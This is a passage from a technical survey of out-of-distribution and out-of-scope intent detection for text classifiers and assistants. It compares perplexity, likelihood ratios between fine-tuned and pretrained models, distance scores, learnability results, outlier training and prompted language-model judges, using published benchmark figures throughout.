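Averaging over a long text hides small edits. If an annotator changes five words in a 230-token review, and each change lowers a token's log-probability by 3, the average log-probability falls by only 0.065 and perplexity rises by about 7%. That is probably small compared with ordinary differences between reviewers. Averaging hides a change much less in a ten-token customer message.

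Arora and colleagues count the edited reviews as semantic shift because the edits change the words that predict the label. But the reviews are still positive or negative, so under a definition based on labels alone they are not OOD, and a good sentiment classifier should classify them correctly. The test is better evidence about sensitivity to small changes than about the detection of new classes.

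Perplexity can also be lower for OOD text than for ID text. With MNLI as ID, the researchers used a set in which one sentence of each pair had "and true is true" appended five times, and perplexity had an AUROC of 0.196. In another set, the second sentence repeated the first with a word replaced by its opposite. The AUROC for perplexity was 0.045, meaning that a random OOD pair had lower perplexity than a random ID pair about 95% of the time. MSP was near chance on both sets, with AUROCs of 0.516 and 0.553.

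Repetition makes tokens easy to predict. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens and a perplexity of 30. Adding 20 repetitive tokens with a perplexity of 2 lowers the perplexity of the whole text to √(30 × 2), or about 7.7. Arora and colleagues point out that an attacker could get an OOD text accepted by adding repetition.

Barkley and colleagues give a more general reason why models sometimes assign OOD inputs a higher likelihood than ID ones. Typical inputs lie in the thin shell described earlier, not where the density is highest. A detector could reject texts whose probability is either unusually high or unusually low. That would catch the repetitive sentences, but not a balance question with the same perplexity as a transfer request.

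Distance scores can fail in a similar way. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) measured how nine features of a language model's internal states differed between ordinary and hateful messages. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.644, but distance from the ordinary messages reached only 0.444. The centre of the hateful group was further from the reference point, but its members were packed more tightly, so many of them lay closer to that point than ordinary messages did.

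### The effect of length

Raw likelihood tends to be higher for short texts because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. If tokens have an average log-probability of −3, a sentence of 10 tokens scores −30 and a newsgroup post of 289 tokens scores −867. When Arora and colleagues used log p(x) with IMDB as ID, the AUROC on the much shorter SST-2 sentences was close to 0, compared with 0.969 when they used perplexity.

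Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found the same effect in much larger models. With newsgroup posts as the ID data, the likelihood from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.008 on SST-2 sentences and 0.755 on IMDB reviews, which are nearly as long as the posts.

Perplexity removes most but not all of this effect. The first few tokens of a text are the hardest to predict because little comes before them, and they make up a larger share of a short text. Averages over few tokens also vary more. A short transfer request can therefore have an unusually high perplexity even if its content is ordinary.

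Differences in text length can also make a detector look better than it is. Saghir grouped messages into bins by number of tokens and drew equal numbers of normal and anomalous ones from each bin. On a collection of text messages with spam as OOD, this matching reduced the AUROC of one distance-type score from 0.919 to 0.530. Most of the score's apparent success came from differences in length or from the messages that matching removed. The AUROC of another score rose from 0.528 to 0.805 on the same collection, so uncontrolled length can also hide a useful signal. Saghir did not test likelihood scores, but the same check would be easy to apply to them.

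### Comparing two language models

The ideal score under the Neyman–Pearson lemma needs the OOD density as well as the ID density, so using likelihood alone amounts to assuming that the OOD density is the same for every text. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a monkey typing at random, which is a poor model of what people send to an assistant. A constant density is wrong even for a random typist, who is less likely to produce a particular long string than a particular short one. This is one way to see why raw likelihood handles length badly.

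A likelihood ratio replaces the constant with a second model. Ren and colleagues introduced the version mentioned earlier for bacterial DNA, where plain likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.626. They trained the second model, which they call a background model, on the same sequences after randomly replacing some of the letters, usually 10% to 20%. The replacements destroy specific patterns but keep overall statistics. If both models predict the background equally well, it cancels:

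log p₁(x) − log p₀(x) ≈ log p₁(s) − log p₀(s),

where p₁ is the model of the ID data and p₀ is the background model.

Gangal and colleagues adapted the method to sentences by replacing random words instead of letters and training a small recurrent network as the background model. They found the ratio much more effective than plain likelihood.

Zhang and colleagues use a pretrained language model as p₀ and a copy fine-tuned on the ID texts as p₁. The score is

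S(x) = Σₜ [log p₁(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − log p₀(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)].

The likelihood ratio between the fine-tuned and pretrained models measures how much fine-tuning raised the probability of the text. The paper uses the inverse ratio, so high values mean OOD. The reasoning is that a model trained on trillions of tokens approximates human language in general, and that an unforeseen message will still be human language. The method needs no class labels or OOD examples, and many developers already have both models.

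The table gives AUROC and FPR95 on three sets of requests to assistants. Zhang and colleagues ran all the methods on the same splits. The last row shows Podolskiy and colleagues' Mahalanobis method, which fine-tunes a classifier on the intent labels.

| Score | Labels | ROSTD | SNIPS | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, Llama 2 7B | no | 0.960, 16.8% | 0.912, 39.1% | 0.821, 53.8% |
| Ratio with scrambled text (Gangal and colleagues) | no | 0.981, 7.7% | 0.955, 19.2% | 0.883, 46.3% |
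| Ratio, Llama 2 7B | no | 0.994, 2.3% | 0.993, 2.9% | 0.917, 38.4% |
| Ratio, Llama 2 13B | no | 0.994, 1.8% | 0.995, 2.8% | 0.915, 38.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | yes | 0.998, 0.8% | 0.978, 12.0% | 0.982, 9.2% |

Plain likelihood does reasonably well here because the messages are all short, with requests in ROSTD and SNIPS averaging about seven words. The ratio improves on it on every dataset, most of all on SNIPS, where it cuts the share of accepted OOD requests from 39.1% to 2.9%. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters makes almost no difference.

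On CLINC150, the ratio accepts about four times as many OOD queries as the method with labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that 150 intent labels give the labelled method far more to learn from than the five in SNIPS. The number of intents may also matter because requests covering 150 of them include much of what people might ask an assistant. Fine-tuning on those requests would raise the probability of almost any request, including the OOD ones. Either explanation would produce the pattern in the table, so we can't tell from the table which is right.

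Labels can also enter a likelihood score directly. Gangal and colleagues trained a language model that receives the class label along with the text, which gives p(x | y) for each known class. Adding these up, weighted by how common each class is, gives

p(x) = Σ_y p(x | y) p(y).

They found that this worked better than likelihoods and ratios from models trained without labels.

### What the ratio cancels

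The likelihood ratio cancels only what both models predict equally well. Ordinary grammar cancels, but the way people write to their bank may not, because fine-tuning on transfer requests makes banking language in general more probable. If so, the features that a balance question shares with the known messages don't meet Ren and colleagues' condition for cancelling.

The table below uses invented numbers to show the effect. Each entry is the contribution of one group of words to S(x).

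| Words | Ordinary transfer request | Terse transfer request | Wordy balance question | Film review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banking phrases | +4 | +1 | +7 | −3 |
| Words that mark the intent | +5 | +3 | −2 | −3 |
| Total | +9 | +4 | +5 | −6 |

The film review is easy to reject, but any threshold that accepts the terse request ("Send Ana £50") also accepts the wordy balance question. This happens because banking phrases raise the score by different amounts in different messages. A constant increase would do no harm, since the threshold could shift by the same amount.

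A background model trained on banking messages with many different intents would bring the second row close to zero, so the two transfer requests would score +5 and +3 and the balance question −2. The messages would not need labels. Gangal and colleagues' scrambled sentences are closer in vocabulary to such messages than a general pretrained model's training text is, but their networks were so much smaller than Llama 2 that the results above don't show which kind of background works better.

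Even a perfect background model would not help much if two intents share most of their words. In "Cancel the transfer to my sister", only the first word is unusual for an assistant trained on transfers. Fine-tuning may have made "cancel" less probable, but it also made "transfer to my sister" more probable, so the sum of the words' log-likelihood ratios can still be positive. The labels might not solve this either, since no known class involves cancelling.

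A 2026 follow-up by Shaheen and Mendelson shows that the ratio can perform much worse when classes share a source. They used Gemma 2 with one class of AG News as ID and the other three as OOD. MSP would be useless in this setting, because a classifier with a single class always gives it a probability of 1. With the 2-billion-parameter model, the ratio's AUROC was 0.82 when sports was the known class, 0.76 for business, 0.75 for science and technology, and 0.73 for world news. Error rates at the 95% setting ranged from 67% to 80%. When newsgroup posts were ID and the OOD texts came from other datasets, the ratio had AUROCs of about 0.998 or higher.

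Shared news style is a plausible cause. A model fine-tuned on business stories also learns how the collection's stories are written, which raises the probability it assigns to every other story in the collection. Sports has the most distinctive vocabulary of the four, which would explain why it was easiest. On CLINC150, the ratio did worse with Gemma 2 than with Llama 2 (0.866 against 0.917), so the choice of model or the details of fine-tuning also matter.

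### When the pretrained model is a poor stand-in

*Trust The Typical* objects that the method assumes the pretrained model covers every kind of anomaly. Zhang and colleagues' spam experiments support this objection. After fine-tuning on legitimate text messages only, the 7-billion-parameter ratio had an AUROC of 0.866 on spam, compared with 0.960 for plain likelihood. The 13-billion-parameter ratio was worse, at 0.810. Spam often contains deliberate misspellings, which both models find improbable, so dividing one probability by the other cancels the main sign of spam. On the Enron email collection, however, the ratio was far better than likelihood (0.991 against 0.721).

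The ratio also performs poorly on questions put to specialised chatbots. The researchers tested MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 that other developers had fine-tuned on mathematics, using mathematics problems as ID and two sets of general questions as OOD. The ratio for the question alone usually scored the general questions as more ID than the mathematics problems, with AUROCs of 0.214 and 0.130. The researchers attribute this to short questions carrying too little information, but requests in ROSTD and SNIPS are also short, and the ratio worked well on those.

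A likelier explanation is that developers often train such chatbots to predict only the answers. Fine-tuning then doesn't directly train the model to assign higher probability to in-domain questions, so the ratio for a question has little meaning. Developers could avoid this problem by fine-tuning on the customers' messages themselves.

To address this, Zhang and colleagues let the fine-tuned model answer the question and then score the answer. MetaMath tends to respond to general questions with needless arithmetic or repeated sentences. Scoring the answer given the question raised the two AUROCs to 0.739 and 0.751. With a chatbot for legal questions, however, the same score gave only 0.392 and 0.131, while scoring the answer without the question gave 0.908 and 0.888. Choosing between these scores would require OOD examples, which the method was not supposed to need.

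The ratio also takes more compute than a distance score, because each message has to pass through a large language model twice. If the developers fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation, they only need to store one copy of the model and can switch off the added matrices for the second pass.

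## Whether data from the known classes can be enough

Except for likelihood ratios, which use a second language model to represent all other text, the detectors described so far learn only from the known classes. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that detectors built on a classifier trained this way measure something other than whether an input comes from a different distribution. A distance score measures whether the input's features are unusual, and a confidence score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose. Inputs from a different distribution often do have unusual features or get uncertain labels, but a question about a balance can come from a different distribution and still have ordinary features and get a confident label.

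### Missing features, irrelevant features and label uncertainty

Training a classifier favors only features that help separate the known classes. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

They estimated how much error comes from missing features by training a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, which no real detector could do. They call this classifier an oracle and treat the gap between its AUROC and a perfect AUROC as error that no score based on those features can remove. With the thousand classes of ImageNet as ID and images of other classes as OOD, the gap was still over 5 points for the largest model they tested.

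This error is not necessarily irreducible. A linear classifier can draw only a flat boundary, so it would fail if OOD inputs surrounded the ID ones, while a distance score could separate them perfectly. Classifier confidence also beat Arora and colleagues' word-count oracle on news, so the oracle was not an upper bound.

Even when useful features are present, irrelevant ones can drown them out, as in the earlier 768-dimension example. To measure this effect, Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis to ID and OOD features together and kept the number of components (32, 64, 128 or 256) that gave Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average across four image models, and it closed nearly all of the gap to the linear oracle for the two transformer models.

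The best directions for detection depended on what was missing from the known classes. Components chosen to detect new ImageNet-like classes made the detector worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses only in-distribution data, gave little or no improvement on the transformer models.

Confidence scores can also mislead because a classifier may be unsure about an input from a known class or confident about one from a new class. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so a good classifier should be unsure how to label them. When Li and colleagues used such photographs alone as ID data, confidence scores separated them from new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A small network trained on cars and trucks made the opposite error, confidently labelling dogs as trucks.

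Better estimates of uncertainty don't solve this. Some methods measure how much plausible versions of the classifier disagree, assuming they will disagree about unfamiliar inputs. But the disagreement shrinks as the ID training set grows, even though the added data contains no examples of the missing classes.

Even a perfect model of the ID data can be a poor OOD detector. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD values follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Using the exact ID density as the score gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because values far below 0 also get low density. A model that wrongly puts the mean far below 0 gives higher density to lower values and reaches about 0.92, the best possible AUROC. The ID data don't show that OOD values tend to be higher.

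### What carries over to text

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images. The paper's one text test used BART, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned on MNLI to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the 95% threshold, four confidence-type scores accepted 95.0% to 95.7% of sentence pairs from SNLI and 82.6% to 88.4% from QNLI. SNLI comes from a different source but has the same three labels as MNLI, so a confident answer may well be correct. QNLI is for a different task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, and neither dataset tests a class held out of training.

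In a closer test, reported in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 20NewsGroups without the posts about Mac hardware, then used those posts as OOD inputs. Averaged over five training runs, the AUROC was 0.514 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.571 for kNN distance. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups reached 0.91 on the same kind of embeddings. The embeddings therefore contained most of the information the detectors missed, as with the irrelevant features in the image experiments.

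Mac hardware was the hardest of the clean tests, which also covered images and scanned documents. On most of the other tests with similar ID and OOD data, the supervised classifier beat the best detector by only 0.02 to 0.10. An earlier version of the paper claimed that this gap widens as OOD inputs get closer to the known ones. Balachandran withdrew the claim after noticing that the measure of closeness was itself a detection score. With an independent measure, the correlation weakened from −0.79 to −0.035.

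A large gap can also come from a faulty test. In one document benchmark, Balachandran had labelled memos as OOD even though both the model and the detector had trained on them. A linear classifier separated the memos perfectly, but one detector had an AUROC of 0.326. After retraining without memos, the same detector reached 0.911. The Mac hardware result doesn't have this flaw, because the models never trained on that class.

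Missing features are probably less of a problem in text than in the dog experiment. RoBERTa has learned to predict words on almost every subject before it is fine-tuned on the known classes, whereas the image classifier was trained on just three kinds of picture. Fine-tuning can still discard some of what RoBERTa learned.

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that detection must fail in an extreme case. Suppose an input x consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and the training objective depends only on x₁. A representation z that keeps only what the objective requires then satisfies

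I(x₂; z) = 0,

where I is mutual information, which is zero when one variable gives no information about the other. If the classes depend on x₂, no score computed from z can recognise a new one, and choosing different known classes doesn't help. The paper proposes testing for this with random class hold-out splits. One of its examples is an image model, trained without labels, that paid little attention to eyebrows and mouths and so failed to detect unseen facial expressions.

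A frozen language model doesn't meet these conditions exactly. What a customer wants affects the words they use, so predicting words and recognising intents are not independent, and real models keep more information than their objective requires. The result may be more relevant to a fine-tuned transfer assistant, whose two classes don't depend on whether a message is about transferring money.

### What the learnability theorems show

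Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask when a method trained only on ID data can be guaranteed to work. They start from a set of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions and a set of rules that the method can choose from. Detection is learnable if a single method satisfies, for every pair,

E[R(A(S)) − inf R(h)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0 as n grows.

Here S is a sample of n ID examples, A(S) is the rule the method produces from S, R is the error on a mixture of ID and OOD inputs, and inf R(h) is the lowest error any available rule h can approach. The guarantee must hold for any share of OOD inputs in the mixture.

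Data from the known classes is generally not enough when ID and OOD inputs overlap. Suppose transfer requests are a known class, balance questions are unknown, and one in ten of each consists only of the words "savings account please". If π is the share of messages that are balance questions, accepting the ambiguous messages causes errors on 0.1π of all messages, and rejecting them causes errors on 0.1(1 − π). The better choice depends on whether π is above one half, which can't be determined from training data that contains only transfer requests. Fang and colleagues prove that if every pair of ID and OOD distributions is allowed, detection is not learnable for any set containing at least two different accept-or-reject rules.

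Separating the two distributions isn't always enough. With no overlap, detection is still not learnable if the set of rules meets three conditions:

- It has limited capacity, in the sense of a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many patterns a set of rules can fit.
- For any given input, at least one rule rejects it.
- There is no upper limit on how many inputs a rule can accept.

For ordinary fully connected networks, including those that use MSP or the energy score, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Text messages of limited length meet this condition, but this hardly helps in practice because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token messages.

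The same paper also proves that detection is learnable in some settings. If the inputs are bounded and there are finitely many possible ID distributions, detection is learnable exactly when one rule can come close to both the lowest ID error and the lowest OOD error, for every OOD distribution that might accompany the given ID data. Detection is also learnable, under suitable conditions, if a minimum distance separates ID from OOD inputs, and kNN distance then works in the limit.

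In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relax the definition of learnability by letting the required number of examples depend on the distributions. Lack of overlap between the ID and OOD distributions still doesn't guarantee learnability, but it does if either the ID or the OOD densities are sufficiently smooth. They also study a procedure that accepts only inputs that no permitted OOD distribution could produce. If a known distance τ separates ID and OOD inputs, this procedure accepts everything within τ of a training example, which is nearest-neighbour detection.

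Film reviews plausibly satisfy such a distance condition, but balance questions may not, because unseen news stories lay close to known ones in frozen embeddings. Fang and colleagues note that some near-OOD tasks may involve overlap and so may not be learnable, and they leave a full theory of these tasks as an open problem.

Their later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the impossibility results to AUROC. The best ranking of inputs also depends on which classes are missing. All these theorems concern guarantees over whole sets of distributions. They don't predict how well a detector will do on a particular split, so the good results reported earlier don't contradict them.

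### Training with outliers

If ID data can't show what the missing classes look like, developers can add other data. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be uncertain about a collection of outliers. For K known classes, the loss is

L = average over ID texts of [−log p(y | x)] + α · average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σⱼ log p(j | x′)],

where y is the correct class of an ID text x, x′ is an outlier and α sets the weight of the second term. That term is lowest when every class has the same probability. With two classes, an outlier contributes 0.69 if their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, but 2.31 if they are 0.99 and 0.01. Another option is to add a class for "anything else", which gives K + 1 classes and removes the need for a threshold.

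Li and colleagues object that features separating known inputs from one set of outliers may not separate them from another. When they trained a classifier of everyday objects using varied other photographs as outliers, it got better at detecting most new classes but not handwritten digits. Its accuracy also fell by more than 10% on pictures of the known classes that were noisy or came from other sources. By analogy, a transfer assistant trained to be unsure about unfamiliar text might reject a valid transfer request written like a legal letter.

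Their test of an extra class used keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. Training with more than two kinds of outlier would probably work better. Even so, the failures occurred where a missing class resembled a known one, which is also the difficulty with balance questions.

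### Mixing known examples into artificial outliers

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, make difficult outliers without collecting any text from missing classes. They take the embeddings of two texts from different known intents, h₁ and h₂, and mix them:

h = θh₁ + (1 − θ)h₂,

where θ is a random number between 0 and 1. They label the mixture as out-of-scope. They also use real sentences from other collections, such as reviews and questions about Wikipedia articles, as easier outliers. A classifier with K + 1 classes trains on the known texts and both kinds of outlier while BERT, which produces the embeddings, is fine-tuned.

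They tested this on held-out intents from BANKING77. The table gives F1 for the unseen intents, averaged over ten runs. The third column is the best result among the five earlier methods they compared, including MSP. The last column is the calculated score for a system that rejects every query.

| Intents known | MSP | Best earlier method | With artificial outliers | Rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
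| 25% | 50.0% | 62.5% | 80.1% | about 86% |
| 50% | 29.3% | 60.4% | 67.3% | about 67% |
| 75% | 23.9% | 56.9% | 60.7% | about 40% |

The method has the highest F1 of those tested in every row, but in the first two rows it has no clear advantage over rejecting everything. Rejecting everything would be useless for the known intents, on which the method's F1 was 69.4%, 79.5% and 87.5%. In the last row, where most queries are known, the method leads the best earlier one by less than 4 points. F1 also depends on a single rejection threshold, so a poorly chosen threshold may partly explain MSP's low scores.

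Mixed outliers were far more useful than sentences from other collections. On CLINC150 with 75% of the intents known, F1 for unseen queries was 80.4% with mixed outliers alone, 48.3% with other collections alone and 86.3% with both. This makes sense, because training on film reviews does little to help a classifier tell unseen requests from known ones. However, accuracy on BANKING77 dropped noticeably when the number of mixed outliers per training batch was raised to 5,000, perhaps because some of them fell inside known classes.

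Mixtures lie between known classes, which is where fine-tuning seems to place many unseen texts. But they can't represent a feature that no known class has. For example, if the only known classes are domestic and international transfers, every mixture lies on a line between two transfer requests. If balance questions differ from both classes in some other direction, the mixtures don't cover them.

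More recent work still uses mixtures. *DROID* (2025), a detector for out-of-scope intents, describes combining them with sentences from other domains as effective. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) makes outliers from known messages in another way. It gives a language model a customer message and descriptions of three intents, with the correct one left out, and trains the model to answer "out of scope". These outliers are real messages from the right domain, and only the list of intents has changed.

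### Outliers written by language models

A language model can also generate the outliers. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) did this with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*. For OOD texts similar to the known ones, they put known examples in the prompt, and they filtered out repetitive or low-quality results. They then fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to sort texts into two known classes and an OOD class.

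The table gives AUROC and FPR95 for the four tests they call near-OOD. In the first two, the ID data is Civil Comments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. The last two use BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers labelled by type of harm, and divide those types into known and unseen. The last column gives results for the same kind of model trained on real OOD texts from each test.

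| ID texts | OOD texts | MSP | Energy | Generated outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | SST-2 film reviews | 0.543, 92.3% | 0.733, 70.4% | 0.977, 10.2% | 1.000, 0.1% |
| Civil Comments | ToxiGen, machine-written hate speech | 0.658, 92.8% | 0.687, 84.9% | 0.966, 12.7% | 0.987, 4.8% |
| BeaverTails, unethical behaviour | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 0.720, 89.7% | 0.659, 92.5% | 0.846, 55.8% | 0.945, 22.0% |
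| BeaverTails, unethical behaviour | Discrimination and hate speech | 0.536, 93.4% | 0.590, 92.9% | 0.744, 66.4% | 0.864, 50.6% |

Only the last two rows keep the dataset fixed, and the gains there are smaller. In both, generated outliers closed a little over half of the AUROC gap between the better baseline (MSP or energy) and the model trained on real outliers, but more than half of the unseen texts still passed as known. Even the model trained on real outliers accepted about half of the discrimination and hate speech as known, which suggests that the categories overlap.

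Accuracy on the known BeaverTails classes also fell, from 83.5% for an ordinary classifier to 68.9% in the third row and 79.8% in the fourth. A separate detector avoids this loss of accuracy because it leaves the original classifier unchanged. Abbas and colleagues found that this setup detected OOD texts about as well on the Civil Comments tests, but they did not report its results on the BeaverTails splits.

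The comparison favours generated outliers in two ways. Abbas and colleagues trained a separate model for each test on outliers meant to resemble that test's OOD texts, so they had anticipated the kind of input to reject. They also compared the method only with scores computed from a classifier, not with Mahalanobis or kNN distance.

They did find some transfer to a kind of outlier they had not generated. A model trained on generated hate speech and mathematics problems rejected every programming problem at the 95% threshold. But programming problems are about as unlike online comments as mathematics problems are, so this is a cross-domain test.

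A bank that expects questions about balances could have a language model write hundreds of examples, but it could also use those examples to train a new known class. The harder task is to recognise an intent that nobody thought to describe. To measure how well a detector does this, researchers could generate outliers for some of a domain's missing intents and test the detector on the others, reporting results separately for intents similar to the generated ones and intents unlike them. None of the text experiments above uses this design.

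## Asking a language model to judge from class descriptions

Developers can also describe the known classes in a prompt and ask a language model whether a message fits any of them. This needs no stored embeddings or outliers. The prompt can also include information that a detector can't learn from the known classes alone, for example that the transfer assistant handles only requests to move money.

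### A boundary written in words

A prompt for the transfer assistant might read:

> This assistant handles two kinds of request. "Domestic transfer": the customer wants to send money to an account in the same country. "International transfer": the customer wants to send money to an account abroad. Reply with the name of the matching request, or "unknown" if neither fits. Message: "What is in my bank accounts?"

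A prompted model processes the class descriptions and the message together, whereas a distance-based detector compares only vectors and never uses the descriptions. The prompted model can compare "what is in" from the message directly with "wants to send money" from a description, and give little weight to their shared subject of bank accounts. It then generates a class name or "unknown".

The right answer here is "unknown", but the model might reply "domestic transfer" because it is the closest option. It might also reply "balance enquiry", which describes the message correctly but isn't on the list. Developers can program the software to treat any unlisted label as a rejection.

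Other errors come from how the classes are worded. "Move £50 to my savings" may be misjudged because the descriptions don't mention the customer's own accounts. If the model were given only the label "transfers", without a description, "Cancel the transfer to my sister" would seem to fit.

Wang, He and colleagues (2024) found similar errors in *Beyond the Known* when they gave ChatGPT lists of known intents. It assigned "Can you tell me if my topup has been cancelled?" to an intent about top-up charges. With all 150 CLINC150 intents in the prompt, it invented a label for about 8.5% of the test queries, such as "math" for a question about prime numbers. In *TRACER* (2026), a study of ways to reduce the cost of classification, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 also produced seven labels outside the CLINC150 list, including "pause_music". That prompt required exactly one listed intent and included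 no option to reject a query.

### Forcing messages into a known class

Wang and colleagues held out intents from BANKING77 and told ChatGPT to answer "unknown" for any query outside the known intents. It rejected 39.1% of the unseen-intent queries when a quarter of the intents were known, 22.2% when half were known and 15.6% when three quarters were. UniNL, a fine-tuned classifier that scores queries by their nearest neighbours, rejected 93.0%, 78.2% and 85.7%.

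In a test with 20 known intents, GPT-4 was much better than ChatGPT at classifying known queries (87.5% against 74.8%), but the two models rejected almost the same share of unseen ones (49.5% against 48.5%). Both are 2023 models, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

*LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) used a harsher test, removing the correct label for each BANKING77 query and leaving the other 76. GPT-4o chose "none-of-them" for 1.8% of the queries when it appeared among the options, and for 6.2% when it appeared only in the instructions. On simple reading questions with the right answer removed, GPT-4o chose it about 80% of the time. The banking labels are much more similar to one another, and some of the remaining ones may have been defensible answers.

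The same tendency appeared across 28 models in *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), which used multiple-choice exam questions. Average accuracy was 73.8% on the original questions and 35.0% when "none of the above" was the right answer.

*OffTopicEval* (2025) tested models that had been given a specific purpose and found that even the strongest fell far short of reliably refusing out-of-domain queries. Short additions to the prompt that directed the model back to the query or to its instructions helped substantially.

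*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) sorted incidents involving language models into a fixed list of security risks. About 38% of the incidents in its labelled sample fitted no category. A frontier model recognised about half of these as fitting none, while an older classifier recognised none of them because it always picked a category.

### More classes and broader labels

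Wang and colleagues also varied the number of known intents while keeping 20 unseen ones. The table shows the percentage of unseen-intent queries that each system rejected. The examples are sample queries for each known intent that were included in ChatGPT's prompt.

| Known intents | ChatGPT, no examples | ChatGPT, one example | ChatGPT, five examples | UniNL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.6 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 90.9 |
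| 10 | 51.7 | 76.8 | 79.5 | 89.1 |
| 20 | 48.5 | 62.4 | 65.8 | 87.9 |
| 30 | 30.6 | 54.4 | 47.6 | 78.1 |
| 40 | 31.9 | 45.6 | 32.8 | 77.3 |

Part of the decline comes from the task itself, since a longer list of known intents is more likely to contain one close to an unseen intent. UniNL's results fell too, but much less. With 40 known intents, giving ChatGPT five examples instead of one raised its accuracy on known queries from 76.5% to 86.8% but made it worse at rejecting unseen ones. More examples may offer more superficial matches.

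Broad labels have a similar effect. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) wrote 20 specific shopping intents, such as asking for a laptop within a budget, and merged up to five of them into one label. Broader labels and longer lists of labels both reduced the AUROC of the prompted models more than that of a fine-tuned sentence encoder. But broader labels hardly changed the prompted models' accuracy on known intents, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would miss the problem.

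Precise labels can also be too similar for a model to tell apart. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, prompted 41 models of up to 9 billion parameters with lists of intents. On a set of voice-assistant requests, the most common error for 21 of the models was to label a request to play music as a query about music. The study didn't test whether models could reject requests that fit none of the listed intents, but a model that confuses two listed intents could also confuse a listed intent with an unlisted one.

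*AD-LLM* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2024) held out one class from each of several news collections, which is closer to same-domain shift. The language model received a prompt naming the known classes and gave an explanation followed by an anomaly score. The table gives AUROCs, with the best of 18 conventional detectors in the last column. That detector was always OpenAI embeddings combined with LUNAR, a neural network for finding local outliers.

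| Collection and known classes | Missing class | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with descriptions | Best conventional detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 3 | World | 0.823 | 0.910 | 0.933 | 0.926 | 0.923 |
| BBC News, 4 | Entertainment | 0.791 | 0.821 | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.973 |
| N24News, 23 | Food | 0.627 | 0.821 | 0.767 | 0.879 | 0.832 |

GPT-4o was about as good as the best conventional detector on the two datasets with few known classes, and worse on N24News, which has 23. Those 23 include "Health", "Well" and "Travel", any of which could plausibly cover an article about food. GPT-4o also wrote descriptions of the known classes, which helped most on N24News, but DeepSeek-V3 did worse with them on AG News.

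When the prompt also named the missing class, GPT-4o's AUROC on N24News rose from 0.767 to 0.990. The model could evidently recognise food articles, but without the class name it didn't reliably treat them as outside the list. A deployed assistant has no list of missing classes, but a language model can suggest some. *Coarse-to-Fine Open-Set Graph Node Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) applies this to near-OOD cases by having the model name plausible classes that belong to the same broad category but aren't on the known list, then choose among the known and suggested classes. For the transfer assistant, the suggestions would probably include balance enquiries. Like training on outliers written by a language model, this method would miss intents that the model didn't suggest.

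A language model can detect out-of-scope queries well even when the list of classes is long. Rodrigues and Vas gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the names of all 150 CLINC150 intents, without examples, and it caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope queries. Their fine-tuned RoBERTa caught only 58.1%, but it also made fewer false rejections. The reported F1 scores imply that it wrongly rejected about 0.2% of known-intent queries, compared with about 3.5% for Claude. Claude therefore came fairly close to Podolskiy and colleagues' fine-tuned detector, which catches 92.7% of out-of-scope queries when it wrongly rejects 5% of known-intent ones.

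Most of these out-of-scope queries are also unrelated to any one known domain, so we can learn little from the result about balance questions. Rodrigues and Vas came close to a harder test when they split the 150 intents into two lists of 75. Claude was about 94% accurate on each list, and switching lists took only a change of prompt. They did not report whether Claude, given one list, would reject requests from the other.

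### Sending only uncertain messages to the language model

In Rodrigues and Vas's tests, Claude took a median of 981 milliseconds per query, compared with 2.4 for RoBERTa. 5% of Claude's calls took longer than about 1.8 seconds. They put the price at $0.25 per 1,000 queries. For an assistant that has to reply immediately, the delay may matter more than the cost.

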